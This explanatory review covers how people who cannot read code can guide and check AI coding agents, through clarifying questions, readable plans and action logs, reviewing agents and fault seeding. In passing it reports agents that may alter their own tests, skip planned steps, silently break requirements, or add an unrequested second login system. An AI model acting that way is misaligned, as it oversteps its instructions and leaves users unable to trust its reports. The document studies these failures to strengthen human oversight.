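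A question Q consists of a precondition φ, which describes the type of case, and the outcomes ψ₁ to ψₖ, which become the answer options. It is valid if it meets two requirements:

- coverage: every candidate program produces at least one of the outcomes whenever φ holds
- mutual exclusion: no candidate satisfies two of them.

Each candidate then belongs to exactly one answer, so the user's choice tells Socrates which candidates to keep. The value of a question depends on how evenly it divides them. If H is the set of candidates and Hᵢ is the group that fits answer i, the disambiguation power of the question is

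DP(Q) = 1 − (size of the largest group Hᵢ) / (size of H)

This is the share of candidates that the question is certain to eliminate, whichever answer the user gives.

Suppose the bakery owner's rule about half refunds was never meant for customers who cancel on the morning of collection, when the cake is already boxed. Of the agent's twelve candidate programs, five refund half the price for these cancellations, four give credit towards a later order, and three give nothing. A question about them has a DP of 1 − 5/12 = 7/12, so even the least helpful answer removes seven of the twelve programs. If ten programs gave a refund, one gave credit and one gave nothing, the DP would be only 1/6, and the owner would probably confirm what most of the programs already do.

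A question can also divide the candidates well and still be hard to understand. A case in which a customer cancels one of three cakes, paid partly with a voucher, on a public holiday might separate many programs, but the owner would have to read it twice. Barnaby and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty for complexity, which they measure by the number of conditions in the question:

score(Q) = DP(Q) − λ × complexity(Q)

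The number λ sets how much simplicity matters. With λ = 0.1, two extra conditions lower a question's score by 0.2. The owner's question about late cancellations has a DP about 0.42 higher than the question that splits the programs 10, 1 and 1, so it would still score higher with two more conditions.

Searching for the best combination of precondition and outcomes at once would take too long, so Socrates chooses them one after the other. It can miss the best question overall, but each round is manageable:

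1. For each pair of candidates, Socrates works out conditions under which their results differ.
2. It builds a precondition that separates as many pairs as possible, with a penalty for every condition it adds.
3. It groups the candidates by what they do under that precondition and merges the groups into at most four of roughly equal size.
4. It finds the simplest description that sets each group apart from the others, and a language model puts the question into ordinary words.
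5. The user picks an answer, and Socrates deletes every candidate that does not fit it.

The rounds continue until all the remaining programs behave identically.

Barnaby and colleagues tested Socrates on 157 tasks in four domains: reorganising tables, converting JSON files, editing batches of images and searching for images. It found the right program every time. Two earlier methods that ask the user for the output of a concrete example found it on 77.5% and 76.2% of the table and JSON tasks, and a third found it on 85.5% of the image tasks. The researchers report that, in the worst domain, an earlier method failed on 36% of the tasks. These methods usually failed because they compared the remaining programs only on a fixed set of inputs, so they could end up with a program that was right on those inputs but wrong on others. Socrates instead compares programs over all inputs that satisfy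 a condition.

The perfect score depends on favourable conditions, in which the right program was always among the candidates and an automatic answerer always chose correctly. Barnaby and colleagues prove that Socrates reaches the right program under these conditions, so the experiment mainly confirms that their implementation works.

In a separate study, 18 participants correctly answered 88.5% of the multiple-choice questions and 64.1% of the questions about concrete examples. The paper reports this gain of about 24 percentage points as a 38% improvement. The gain was largest for images, where people tended to overlook objects, and smallest for tables. All the participants were computer science students with programming experience, so the study does not show how well people who don't program would do.

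Even 88.5% accuracy is a problem for Socrates because it deletes candidate programs permanently, so a single wrong answer deletes the right one. It needed an average of four to six questions per task, depending on the domain. If mistakes are independent, someone with 88.5% accuracy has about a 61% chance of answering all four questions correctly on a four-question task.

APEL's method of updating probabilities is more forgiving. Assume that the owner answers correctly 80% of the time and that her errors divide evenly between the other two options. Before she answers, the group of four programs that give credit has a probability of 4/12, or 1/3. If she chooses "credit", the new probability is

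(0.8 × 1/3) / (0.8 × 1/3 + 0.1 × 5/12 + 0.1 × 3/12) = 0.80

The refund group falls to 0.125 and the group that pays nothing to 0.075. If the system checks by asking about a similar cancellation, a second "credit" answer raises the credit group's probability to 0.97. If the owner chooses "refund" instead, refund leads credit by 0.53 to 0.43, and the system should ask again. The calculation assumes that the second answer is independent of the first. If the owner thinks "credit" means a payment to the customer's credit card, she will make the same mistake twice, and the system will assign a high probability to the wrong program.

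### How many questions the user has to answer

Chan and Cotterell (2026), in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, derived a limit on the number of questions. Their system treats programs as equivalent if they agree on a sample of test inputs, and it stops when one group of equivalent programs has more than half of the total probability. Let p be the probability of the right group at the start, at most 1/2, and let γ be the least information that any answer provides, measured in bits. The number of questions T then satisfies

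T ≤ ⌊(1/γ) × log₂(1/(2p))⌋ + 1

where the brackets mean rounding down. An answer provides at least −log₂(q) bits if q is the probability of the most likely answer.

In the bakery, suppose all twelve programs are equally likely and only one does everything the owner wants, so p is 1/12. The question with the 5, 4, 3 split provides at least 1.26 bits. If every question provided at least that much, she would need at most three. With questions as lopsided as the 10, 1, 1 split, which guarantees only 0.26 bits, the limit rises to ten. The limit grows slowly as the right program becomes less likely. Even if p is one in a million, 19 questions of at least one bit each are enough.

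The limit assumes that the user never makes a mistake and that the system gives the right program some probability from the start. It guarantees only that the questions will end. The system still returns a wrong program if a wrong group of programs started with more probability than the right group and fits every answer the user gave. Chan and Cotterell found that this is common, because language models put too much probability on the interpretation they rank as most likely.

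The method was tested on 1,114 Python functions of 2 to 74 lines, using six open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and an automatic source of correct outputs. Accuracy was up to 22 percentage points higher than when the model chose its own questions, but the best result was only 41.5%. Depending on the model, 34% to 63% of runs ended with a wrong program, and in 13% to 49% of runs none of the model's programs fit the known examples. Current coding models are far stronger and would often propose the right function, but it is unclear whether they would also propose enough different ones.

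### When all the candidates make the same mistake

*Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026) found that a model given an unclear request often writes programs that do not differ from one another. In one example, a function had to return the largest value in a list of whole numbers, decimals and text. The task's author wanted the largest whole number, but every program Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote returned the largest number of any kind. A system that asks the user questions only when the programs differ would ask nothing here and deliver the wrong program.

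The researchers had three models each write ten programs for each of several hundred simple tasks with deliberately unclear descriptions. In 23% to 55% of the tasks, depending on the model and the type of flaw, all ten programs behaved the same way and were wrong. They then simulated a conversation in which GPT-4.1 mini asked a question whenever its programs behaved differently. In 32% of the tasks whose descriptions left something out, the conversation ended with a wrong program and no question.

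Overall, asking questions still raised the share of correct programs for these incomplete descriptions from 32.7% to 51.3%. But after one question, the share of tasks in which all the programs followed the same wrong reading rose from 32% to 42%. The questions can only cover differences among the programs the model has produced. If some of the bakery's candidate programs round a refund to the nearest penny and others don't, but all of them refund the wrong customer, the owner will be asked only about the rounding.

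Writing more programs reduces the problem but is expensive. Richter and Papadakis would need 300 programs per task to be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of further programs would reveal a new interpretation. They estimate that this would cost more than $391 for 378 small functions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with $1.30 for one program per function.

A remedy that takes fewer resources is to create the disagreement on purpose. *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (Mitsui, 2026) first has a model list the points that a request leaves open. For each point, the model writes two throwaway programs that should differ only on that point, along with an input that might make their results differ. The system runs both programs and keeps the input only if the results do differ. If the request is to compute the volume of a sphere, one open point is what to do with a negative radius. The system would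 keep a radius of −2, because one program reports an error and the other returns −33.51, but would discard a radius of 3.5, because both programs return the same volume.

Mitsui tested this on 40 small tasks, each with one open decision. Two current models found an input for which the two readings give different results in 92.5% of the tasks. The input isolated the intended decision in 85% of the tasks for one model and 90% for the other. Of 600 test suites that models wrote in the ordinary way, 42.7% contained no test that could distinguish the two readings. A non-programmer who sees that all the tests have passed may therefore still not know which reading the program follows.

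The system saves the user's choice as a permanent test, which Mitsui calls a decision pin. This could help in long projects, where an agent may lose an early instruction when it summarises the conversation. If the owner's choice about late cancellations is saved as a test, the agent can rerun it after every change. However, no users took part in the experiment. Each task also contained only one open decision, so the experiment did not test what happens when hundreds of pins accumulate and some contradict each other.

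Naming the open points also produces too many questions. *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses program behaviour to select the ones worth asking. A model proposes questions with two plausible answers each and writes three programs for each answer. The method runs all six programs on the same inputs and keeps the question only if the two groups give different results on at least one input. A group's result counts only if at least two of its three programs agree on it, so that a bug in one program isn't mistaken for a real choice. The user then gets at most five questions.

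On 419 incomplete programming tasks, averaged over four models, CONTRA asked 38% of the questions that the test's designers considered necessary, and 45% of its questions were useful. An older method that asks whenever sampled programs disagree asked 28% of the necessary ones, and only 17% of its questions were useful. The answers in the test came from a prepared list. Fang and colleagues have released CONTRA as an add-on for Claude Code.

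### From a small function to a whole website

All these experiments use small programs, and the method gets harder to apply as the program grows. APEL's candidates already lacked the right query for 31% of the most difficult requests, and asking the user more questions can't fix that. A website with twenty open decisions and three options for each has about 3.5 billion possible versions. Generating even twelve complete versions would take more than 300 million tokens, at the average length of the long tasks collected by Desai and colleagues.

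The agent could instead handle one decision at a time and write alternatives only for the part of the program it affects. If the decisions were independent, the owner could settle all twenty with twenty questions. But in a long task, decisions often depend on one another, and some have no visible effect at first. A site that stores a single price for each order looks the same as one that stores a price for each cake until a customer cancels part of an order. The system can distinguish the two only if it tests placing an order and then cancelling part of it. If it doesn't, the owner will eventually see a wrong refund, but she won't be able to tell from it that the cause is how the site stores prices.

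Socrates can find such conditions by logical analysis, but only in small special-purpose languages. For each new domain, someone has to supply a program that generates candidates, a tool that analyses them, and a vocabulary for describing inputs and outputs. A cake-ordering site relies on a database, a payment company and an email service, and no such analysis covers them all together.

The method also depends on what the user knows about her own field. The owner can say what refund a customer should get for a cancelled cake, but she may not know how long the site should keep customers' phone numbers. Seeing one version of the site that deletes them after a month and another that keeps them for ten years would not help her decide. If she guesses, the system treats the guess as her intention.

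Security and backups are harder still to judge this way, because programs that differ in them can return the same results. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that APEL considers only inputs and outputs, so it cannot choose between programs on grounds such as efficiency. A site with backups and one without would handle every ordinary order identically. APEL would put them in the same group, Socrates would have no reason to continue, and CONTRA would discard a question about backups because the answer did not change the output. The candidates might not differ at all, because they could all lack safeguards that nobody asked for, as the generated code in *Context Before Code* did.

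The system can reveal some of these differences by including the failure in the test case. For example, it could turn the question tree's question about a breakdown on a Friday evening into a test by simulating a broken disk and showing the owner which orders each version recovers. But a person or a model would first have to think of testing for a broken disk.

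## Showing the user plans and intermediate results

A user who judges a program only by its results can notice a fault without knowing its cause. If some of the bakery's customers receive two confirmation emails for one order, the owner will hear about it, but she can't tell the agent where the second email comes from. Several research groups therefore want to give users something readable between the code and the finished product, such as a plan, a record of what the agent did, or a program divided into labelled parts.

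### Why comments on the result can go in circles

Wang and Wang (2026), in *The Observability Gap*, tested output-only feedback, in which a person comments on a finished program's output without seeing its code or running state. Their agents wrote scripts for Blender, a program for making 3D scenes, using ready-made models. Each scene had to contain a house with two or three trees and one or two cars around it. A coding agent wrote a script, another agent ran it to produce an image, and a person commented on the image alone. A review agent then saved proven functions for the next cycle in a library that started empty.

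A scene counted as a full success only if it met four criteria:

- all the required objects were there
- they stood on the ground
- they did not run into each other
- their sizes were plausible.

The researchers varied how much detail the instructions gave. Group A received only general goals, group B also received numerical limits and size ranges, and group C received named methods, including a standard algorithm for detecting collisions. Each of these groups had two cycles of five runs, and no run fully succeeded. The agents regularly met three of the four criteria but failed on collisions every time. Group D's only rule about the code was to leave the ground out of the collision checks. In three separate tests, each with an empty library, its agents produced successful scenes within three cycles.

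Three consecutive runs from group C show what went wrong without that rule:

1. The instructions required the program to check for collisions with all the objects in the scene, and the ground is one of those objects. A tree that stands on the ground touches it, so the program rejected every position, ran out of time and left out trees or cars.
2. The person saw that objects were missing and reported it.
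3. The agent rewrote the code that loads and places objects. The trees and cars now appeared, but the new code no longer checked for collisions with the house, and objects overlapped.
4. The person reported the overlap.
5. The agent put everything back into the collision checks, including the ground, and the program ran out of time again.

Both comments were accurate, but neither contained the solution, which was to check the house and ignore the ground. Wang and Wang explain this with three layers: the code, the state of the program while it runs, and the image. Many different faults in the first two layers can produce the same image. Trees may be missing because the program ran out of time, a file failed to load, or the trees are outside the picture. The agent has to guess the cause, and a wrong guess can remove the symptom while breaking something that used to work. The agent also treated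 each comment as a separate correction and did not look for code that would satisfy both.

The same thing could happen with the bakery's duplicate emails. Suppose the payment company notifies the site of every payment and repeats the notice if the site is slow to respond. The site sends an email for each notice, so some customers get two. The owner complains, and the agent makes the site ignore repeated notices. But sometimes the site crashes before sending the first email, and those customers now get none. She complains again, and the agent undoes the change. The site should record which orders it has already emailed customers about, but there is no hint of that in the customers' complaints.

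Wang and Wang call the general problem a "feedback paradox". Commenting on the output saves the user work but may not lead to a solution. To give feedback that would, she has to do the inspection she was supposed to avoid.

### What the experiment leaves open

Group D received the answer from people who already knew the cause, and nobody in the experiment saw a plan, a log or a summary. Its results therefore do not show that a better display would have helped. Group D also had up to three cycles, whereas the researchers stopped the other groups after two. Wang and Wang's workshop paper draws its results from one evaluator, one kind of scene and one family of models, Claude.

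The instructions partly caused the failure in group C, because their wording required a check against the ground, but groups A and B failed without that instruction. A coding agent can also usually read its own code and the record of a timeout, even if the user can't. A stronger model might have found the cause from the same two comments, so the failure may be due as much to the agent's weakness as to the person's limited view.

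The experiment still supports a narrower claim, that accurate comments on a result may not lead an agent to the cause, even when the agent needs only one more fact to do the job. A display might have supplied that fact. Wang and Wang suggest showing users events such as repeated collisions and timeouts, but did not test this. If the person had read "no place found for tree 1: every position touches the ground", they could have corrected the agent with common sense alone.

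Similar cycles occur in real projects. In *Repair as Representational Work*, Sato (2026) analysed 18 public accounts of people trying to correct AI-generated work, 13 of them about code. In five of these 13, repairs repeatedly broke something else. A development manager asked for icons next to file names, but the icons did not appear and the file preview stopped working. Fixing the preview then removed the line numbers. Elsewhere in his log, nine messages in a row concerned the same defect, and eight added no new information. Sato did not choose the accounts at random, so they don't show how common such cycles are.

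In these accounts, users got better results when they stated a condition the result had to meet than when they only reported a fault. One user with very little programming ability had failed several times to get a bug fixed. The agent fixed it after he demanded a test that would confirm the repair.

### Dividing a program into parts that people can check

The idea of a readable layer is older than today's coding agents. *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) studied whether people can repair a faulty program more easily after a model divides it into short functions, each with a description of what it does. The study used contest problems that GPT-4 had failed to solve. All 30 participants could program in Python. Eleven were experts, including six olympiad medallists. The 19 "non-experts" could solve medium problems on the practice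 site LeetCode but hardly any of the hard ones.

A bad division can confuse people, so the researchers measured how much each one helped. They called this its assistive value:

assistive value = ∫₀ᵀ eval(program after t minutes of repair) dt

Here eval is the share of test cases that the program passes, and T is the time allowed. The value is higher when people get to a good program sooner. Suppose a program passes half its tests until someone fixes it completely. Over an hour, a fix after 10 minutes gives a value of 10 × 0.5 + 50 × 1 = 55, and a fix after 50 minutes gives 35. The researchers showed GPT-4 five pairs of better and worse divisions, with comments from the people who had used them. GPT-4 then criticised and improved new divisions and chose the most promising one.

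| Repaired programs that passed every test | Original program | Divided program |
|---|---|---|
| Non-experts | 30.0% | 63.3% |
| Experts | 56.7% | 90.0% |

With the divided programs, non-experts did about as well as experts did without them. They passed an average of 68% of the test cases after 12 minutes instead of 40, a speedup of 3.3 times, compared with 2.4 times for experts. Nearly all the benefit came from the harder problems. In one program, two of the new functions each handled a special case, which made it easy to notice that a third case was missing.

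When people compared two divisions without doing the repair, they preferred the one measured as more helpful 49.5% of the time, no better than chance, while GPT-4 chose correctly 78.1% of the time. This is a reason to be cautious about studies that ask users which display they like.

The bakery owner has far less programming skill than the "non-experts" in this experiment, because she can't read even a short function. Wen and colleagues left studying people who can't program to future work. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, later tested a related idea with marketing and sales professionals who had no professional programming experience. They read plain-language descriptions of data analyses and looked for flaws. In one task, the model had to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but had tried only one price. Five of ten people noticed this when the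 description was in ordinary paragraphs, and eight of nine did when its steps were clearly separated.

This was the only flaw for which the separate steps made a substantial difference. When each step also came with two alternative methods, only four of nine people noticed the problem with the price. Many of the alternatives were technical, so they added text without helping readers judge it. The groups were small, but the result suggests that dividing the work helps non-programmers when they can spot the flaw using common sense once they look at the right step.

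### Plans that the user approves

Many coding agents can write a plan and wait for approval before they change any code. Felder, Cena and Chen (2026), in *WAYPOINT*, interviewed ten software practitioners about such plans. Six of them skimmed plans, limited the time they spent on them or simply let them through, and five had accepted plans they did not fully understand. The researchers then built Waypoint, which turns the plan into a document with separate parts:

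- the scope, including what the agent will leave out and which sources it could not reach
- assumptions, each marked as found in the code, taken from a named source, due for a later test, or unsupported
- important decisions, with the reasons and the rejected alternatives
- acceptance criteria, which either come with a command the agent can run or require a person's judgement.

Waypoint hides the technical details by default, but the user can open them. She can comment on any passage, reject an assumption or a decision, edit the text and add criteria. The agent then revises the plan, and it starts work only after she accepts it.

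Felder and colleagues tested Waypoint on 16 regular users of coding agents, all with professional software experience. Each person planned one new feature for a bookmark manager with Waypoint and another with the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex. One feature let users restore deleted bookmarks, and the other let them arrange bookmarks in a custom order. Agents then carried out all 32 plans without further human help.

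| | Ordinary plan mode | Waypoint |
|---|---|---|
| Average time for review and revision | 8.2 minutes | 18.0 minutes |
| Requests for tests or evidence | 6 | 20 |
| Corrections or additions to required behaviour | 7 | 15 |
| Accepted requests that the agent carried out | 11 of 18 | 31 of 33 |
| Average cost of carrying out the plan | $3.29 | $4.15 |

Participants asked for more with Waypoint than with ordinary plan mode, and the agents did more of what they asked. The requests differed between the two conditions, so the comparison of how much the agents completed is only rough. All 32 programs passed every test of the required behaviour, but so did 16 programs that agents wrote without any plan. The tests missed a good deal. For example, one program from ordinary plan mode passed them all even though the agent had left out the planned changes to the website and the mobile app.

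The participants were more willing to let the agent carry out a Waypoint plan unattended, with an average rating of 3.88 out of 5 compared with 3.38, but they did not do significantly better on a three-question quiz about the plan and the code. Gaining confidence without understanding would be dangerous for a bakery owner, who has less knowledge to rely on. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), a study of agents that help with everyday tasks, also found that plausible plans can easily lead users to misplace their trust.

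A coding agent can do worse with a poor plan than with no plan. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) gave four models different plans for repairing bugs. The published paper covers 21,120 runs (Felder and colleagues cite 16,991). The standard plan was to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a test, change the code and check the change. All four models repaired more bugs with this plan than with none. Overall, though, they did worse with plans that omitted the reproduction or the final check than with no plan. Adding a reasonable step could also hurt, as when one model did worse after being told to run the project's existing tests at the start, probably because the long output distracted it from the bug.

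Some of the damage had little to do with planning. When the researchers removed the reproduction step, DeepSeek-R1 wrote tool requests in the wrong format in 349 cases, which led to repeated errors and ended its attempts. Current models may be less fragile. The study's "poor plan" was also a standard procedure with a step missing, rather than a customer's bad idea.

The finding is still relevant to what a non-programmer should change in a plan. The bakery owner can correct the plan's refund rules because she knows them better than the agent does. But if she deletes a step about reproducing a bug because it looks like a waste of time, she may get a worse repair. A good plan doesn't guarantee a good result, because agents often skip or reorder steps. In the same study, repeating the plan to the agent every five steps raised success rates.

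### Records of what the agent did

The user needs a record of the agent's actions to find out where the work departed from the plan. *From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei et al., 2026) presents VibeTrace, which draws these actions as they happen. Each part of the task has a card with a chain of icons for actions such as searching, editing a file or running a command. Larger icons mean longer actions, and red ones mean failures. The user can open an icon to see the details, or go back to an earlier action and start a new branch with a correction, without losing the work up to that point. A model then tries to turn successful corrections into instructions for later tasks.

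Twenty people with experience of coding agents answered ten multiple-choice questions about what an agent had done and where it had gone wrong. They used VibeTrace's diagrams for half the questions and, for the other half, the text log of OpenCode, the coding agent VibeTrace is built on. They answered 95% of the questions correctly with the diagrams and 76% with the log, and took an average of 44.0 seconds instead of 99.7. Eight expert users also tried VibeTrace on two projects and gave it an average usability score of 85.9 out of 100, but they had no other tool to compare it with.

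With the saved corrections, the agent's success rate rose from 65% to 68% on 20 repair tasks with five runs each. This is a difference of three runs out of 100, which could be chance. Costs fell by 15.5%. The feedback came from an automatic checker, not people.

Two of the expert users' own projects show how much the required knowledge can vary. One user had asked for a web page comparing two interface techniques, and the diagram showed three red error icons. The first appeared because a search service had temporarily refused requests, which did no harm. The other two appeared because the agent had tried to save its notes without permission to write files. A final summary explained this and recommended granting the permission. Without it, the bakery owner would probably not have known which errors mattered.

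The other user wanted an app that suggests meals but disliked the colours the agent chose. He went back to the point just before the agent started building and told it to agree on the design with him first. VibeTrace saved this as a rule, and the agent followed it in a later project. The bakery owner could have done the same.

Researchers have also tested other tools of this kind mainly on programmers. *Vibe-GUIDE* (2026) adds a graph of the project to a coding agent, and all 16 people in its study had formal programming training or a job in software engineering. The participants in *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* reported moderate to high proficiency in Python.

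In *XAI for Coding Agent Failures* (Joshi, 2026), ten software developers and ten people with non-technical jobs in product management, design and data annotation tried to explain why an agent had failed. Each person saw one failure as a raw log, one with an explanation from a general chatbot, and one as a structured report with a diagram, a written explanation and recommended fixes.

| Correct identification of the cause | Raw log | Log with chatbot explanation | Structured report |
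|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 42% | 68% | 89% |
| Non-technical participants | 18% | 52% | 76% |

Non-technical participants with the structured report did better than developers with the raw log. Experts also rated the fixes they proposed at 3.8 out of 5, compared with 1.4 for the raw log. This is the best evidence here that a readable report can help people who would get little from the raw log. But the report included an explanation and recommended fixes, so participants may have repeated them without understanding the failure. They also knew from the start that the agent had failed, whereas a bakery owner would first have to notice the failure.

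The failures were simple ones from short programming exercises. In 18 of the 32, the agent had reached its attempt limit, which the experimenter had sometimes set as low as one. A wrong price structure that causes trouble months later would be much harder to explain in a report.

### What someone who cannot read code can use

In one account Sato analysed, a graphic designer without coding knowledge asked developer friends to review her project. One suggested more descriptive names for parts of the code, and she passed this on to the agent, which made the change. Another remarked that the styling was "inlined", meaning mixed into the page instead of kept in a separate file. She could not use this comment because she could not tell whether the problem was in the code or in the way she had uploaded it. Sato suggests that people can use help when they can pass it on as an instruction without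 first having to make a judgement that is beyond them. This is a hypothesis, since only two of the 18 accounts clearly show help failing in this way, but it fits the larger studies.

By this standard, a middle layer helps the bakery owner when it connects the agent's work to something she knows. If she reads "The payment company reported this payment twice, and the site sent an email each time," she can answer that each order should get only one email. If the same fault is described as "Payment notices are not handled idempotently," she has to ask what that means and trust the answer. A diagram of the agent's actions with that label on a red icon would show her where the problem was, but she still couldn't correct it.

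The same applies to the plans in the Waypoint study. One participant asked that deleted bookmarks stay recoverable for 30 days and that the page show how many days remain. Anyone who uses bookmarks could have asked for that. Another insisted that the server, not the user's browser, determine the order of a list. The agent broke this rule, and the violation could be found only by reading the code. If both requirements appear in the same plan, a non-programmer can judge the first but can only approve or ignore the second.

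A readable layer can also reveal changes that a user would never have looked for. In another of Sato's accounts, a beginner asked an agent to add an email service. The agent also added a second login system that conflicted with the existing one, which led her to rebuild the project. She could not have found the addition in the code, but a plan that mentioned the second login system would at least have given her a reason to ask why the site needed two.

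Even a clear plan leaves the bakery owner dependent on the agent's account of its own work. She can read that the site copies every order to a second location, and a log can show a green mark beside that line. Waypoint has the agent attach a command's output as evidence, but she can't tell whether the command tested the right thing. Someone else who can read the code, or another agent, would have to check the work.

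## Having other agents check the work while the user keeps the final decision

Agents now write code faster than people can read it. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) cites a practitioner whose typical weekly changes grew from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000 with coding agents. A professional can hardly review that much line by line, and the bakery owner can't review any of it. Some researchers therefore want tests and reviewing agents to do the technical checking, while the person decides what the software is for, what the agents may access or change, and what goes live.

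Programmers have stopped reading a layer of code before. When FORTRAN began translating programs into machine code in the 1950s, checking every machine instruction became less practical, and engineers came to rely on proofs and standard test suites for the translators. Ferris and Bonilla think the comparison with coding agents is limited, because an agent has to guess what vague instructions mean and may change its own tests.

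Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, argue that human control has to move from the code to the evidence about the code. They propose a "Verification Contract", which the person approves before the agent starts. It lists the claims that must be demonstrated before release and the evidence each one needs. One claim in their example is that no user can access another user's documents directly, through a search or in an export. The bakery owner could approve the same claim about orders, even though she couldn't judge the tests behind it. The contract grows with the number of requirements and risks, so a larger program doesn't necessarily mean more reading. Sion and April have not yet tried such contracts with users.

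### A healthcare platform built without software training

Ferris and Bonilla describe an operator with no formal training in software engineering who governs a healthcare practice's platform for note-taking, scheduling and payroll. Coding agents wrote the platform, which she could not have built alone. They interviewed her in June and August 2026 and compared her account with six months of project records where they could. She developed her way of supervising the agents as failures exposed weaknesses, rather than designing it in advance.

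A change to the platform goes through six steps:

1. At the start of each session, the main coding agent rereads a rulebook, the lists of open tasks and issues, and saved instructions for recurring jobs.
2. The operator describes the feature she wants, and the agent proposes an approach. She approves or revises it before the agent writes any code.
3. The agent makes the change and runs the project's tests.
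4. A second agent reviews the change in a fresh context, which means that it has not seen the first agent's conversation.
5. The change goes to a private copy of the platform, called a staging site, where the operator tries it out.
6. The change goes live only if she approves it.

She can also ask for wider audits, in which new agents inspect large parts of the system and its records. For difficult decisions, she puts the same question to a "council" of models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Each model gives its recommendation, reasons and risks without seeing the other responses, and then she decides. When she confirms a fault, the agent fixes it, looks for similar faults elsewhere and, where appropriate, adds a test for it. Agents can propose lessons, but only the ones she approves carry over to later sessions. The bakery owner could keep her refund rules in a similar rulebook, which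 the agent would reread every morning.

The operator delegates the building and much of the technical review but keeps control of anything with lasting effects. File permissions and the system's design keep the practice's real data out of the coding agents' reach, even if an agent misunderstands or ignores an instruction. The bakery owner could keep agents from wiping real orders in the same way, but would need someone to set up the permissions and confirm that they work.

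### What the checks covered and how they failed

The researchers compared the platform's checks with four outside standards that hadn't been used to build them: three lists of common software weaknesses and the relevant provisions of US health-privacy law. The existing checks covered 69 of 84 items, or 82%. That is a good result for someone who started without security training, but it doesn't show that the platform is secure, because a check aimed at a weakness can still fail to detect it. The standards are also public, so the models may have learned them in training.

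The operator could judge a page or a workflow by trying it on the staging site. The clearest failures involved things she could not see:

- Several backup monitors confirmed that intermediate steps had happened, but not that a usable backup existed.
- An audit stopped running without reporting a failure.
- A report calculated its pass rate only from the checks that returned a result. If 10 of 40 checks crash and the other 30 pass, such a report shows 100%.
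- A monitor mistook legitimate long-running work for a failure and repeatedly attempted an automatic repair, which disrupted operations.

Missing results, such as a crashed check left out of a report, are especially easy to overlook. In Virk and Liu's study, marketing and sales professionals noticed explicit mistakes more often than omissions.

Ferris and Bonilla draw four concerns from these incidents. The bakery owner could turn them into questions about her backups:

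1. *Does the check observe the outcome itself?* A green mark may only mean that the copying program started. She needs to know that the site can restore an order from the copy.
2. *Is there evidence that it ran?* The report could give the time of the last trial restoration and show a restored order, which she can compare with her own order book.
3. *Would she see a missing result?* If no backup ran on Friday, the report should have a line for Friday that says so.
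4. *What can the check do when it is wrong?* It may send her a message, but it should not be able to replace the live orders with an old copy.

These questions require little programming knowledge, and they would have exposed all four failures in the case. But the case can't show how well the whole arrangement works. It covers one operator and one platform, with no comparison, so it doesn't show whether the platform would have had more defects without the reviewers and audits. Part of the evidence is also the operator's own account, which may be too favourable because she helped create the process. Her account of the failures is more convincing, since she had little reason to invent them.

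### Testing the tests by recreating faults

The operator told the researchers, "I don't trust a test just because it passes." To check a test, she and her agents recreated the failure it was meant to catch and confirmed that the test failed. The general technique, called fault seeding, is to put known faults into a program and count how many the tests detect.

Even programmers find it hard to tell whether a test is right by reading it. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) showed 86 Python programmers short checks that language models had written for small functions. The programmers recognised 74% of the correct checks but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. Plain-language explanations did not improve their judgments overall, and the researchers found no sign that experienced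 programmers did better.

One of the faulty checks was for a function that reports whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given limit. The check compared only numbers with different values, so it ignored identical numbers, which are as close as numbers can be. A reader has to work that out from the code, while a user who relies on fault seeding only has to know what is broken and see whether the check catches it.

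The bakery owner could place an order on a staging site and have the agent cut the connection to the second location where the site stores backups. If the backup check still shows green, it can't detect this failure. If it turns red, she should have the agent restore the connection and see whether the check turns green again, because a check that always shows red would also have shown red when the connection was cut.

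A successful trial shows only that the check catches this fault, and somebody has to think of the fault first. An owner who doesn't know that customers might be able to open each other's orders by changing a number in the web address won't ask the agent to recreate that weakness. The operator in the case study recreated failures that had already occurred. This takes less imagination, but each fault has to cause damage before anyone tests for it. The owner also relies on the agent to create the fault properly. She can confirm for herself that an order has disappeared, but not that the agent has removed a security rule.

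### Why the agent's own tests are weak evidence

Wang and colleagues don't count tests as independent evidence when an agent writes them along with its code, and recent measurements bear this out.

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) had four models write sets of tests from a specification, then ran the tests on correct and incorrect programs. Depending on the model, only 30% to 56% of the sets accepted a correct program written by a person, and 13% to 84% rejected an incorrect one. Fable 5's tests accepted the correct program most often but caught the fewest incorrect ones, though the result for incorrect programs comes from only seven projects. In *FeatureArc* (2026), which tests agents on features that change over several stages, the agents' own tests only weakly predicted whether their code would pass hidden tests for the new behaviour. Code that passed the agents' tests also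 passed the hidden ones 52.9% of the time, compared with 47.9% for code that failed the agents' tests.

*TDD-Agent* (2026) describes how an agent's code can pass the agent's own tests when both the code and the tests leave out something the project requires. The agent revises its code until the tests pass, but this doesn't reveal a fault that none of the tests covers. Most of the failed attempts in the study passed the agent's own tests.

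Real use can expose what such tests leave out. In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026), agents wrote a version of make, a tool that builds software from its source files. It passed all the tests the agents had written, but at first it could build little beyond a simple program. Trying it on real software exposed missing features that took about another week to implement and debug. The bakery owner could similarly have twenty friends order, change and cancel cakes before she opens the site to customers.

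Sion and April tested whether it helps to have a different agent write the tests. Claude Sonnet 5.5 built three small services from written specifications and wrote tests for them. Other agents then wrote tests in a fresh context, either from the specification alone or from the specification first and then from both the specification and the code. The researchers seeded 46 faults and ran the experiment five times.

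| Author of the tests | Seeded faults detected |
|---|---|
| The agent that built the service | 85.1% |
| Same model, fresh context, specification only | 90.6% |
| Same model, fresh context, specification and then code | 95.4% |
| GPT-5.5, fresh context, specification and then code | 85.1% |

One specification required the payment service to recognise a repeated payment request even if the customer had logged in again since the first one. The builder programmed this correctly every time but never tested it, so a later change could have made customers pay twice without failing any of the builder's tests. The tests from the fresh context sometimes caught the fault.

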